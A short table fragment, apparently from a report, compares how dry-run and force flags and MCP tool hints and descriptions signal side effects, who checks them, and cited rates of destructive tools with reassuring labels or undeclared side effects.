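| Dry-run flags, -WhatIf | A preview without the real change | Exceptions such as make's plus-sign lines | Mostly nobody, though Kubernetes rejects undeclared webhooks | Not measured |
| Force and "yes" flags | The command will skip a safeguard | Which safeguard, unless the manual explains it | Nobody | Not measured |
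| MCP hints | Read-only, destructive, idempotent, open-world | Whether anyone can undo the change | Nobody | 5.4% of pairs had a destructive tool with a reassuring label and no server confirmation (Yao and colleagues) |
| MCP tool descriptions | Whatever the author wrote | Whatever the author left out | Nobody | In 2.8%, the main fault was an undeclared side effect (Shi and colleagues) |
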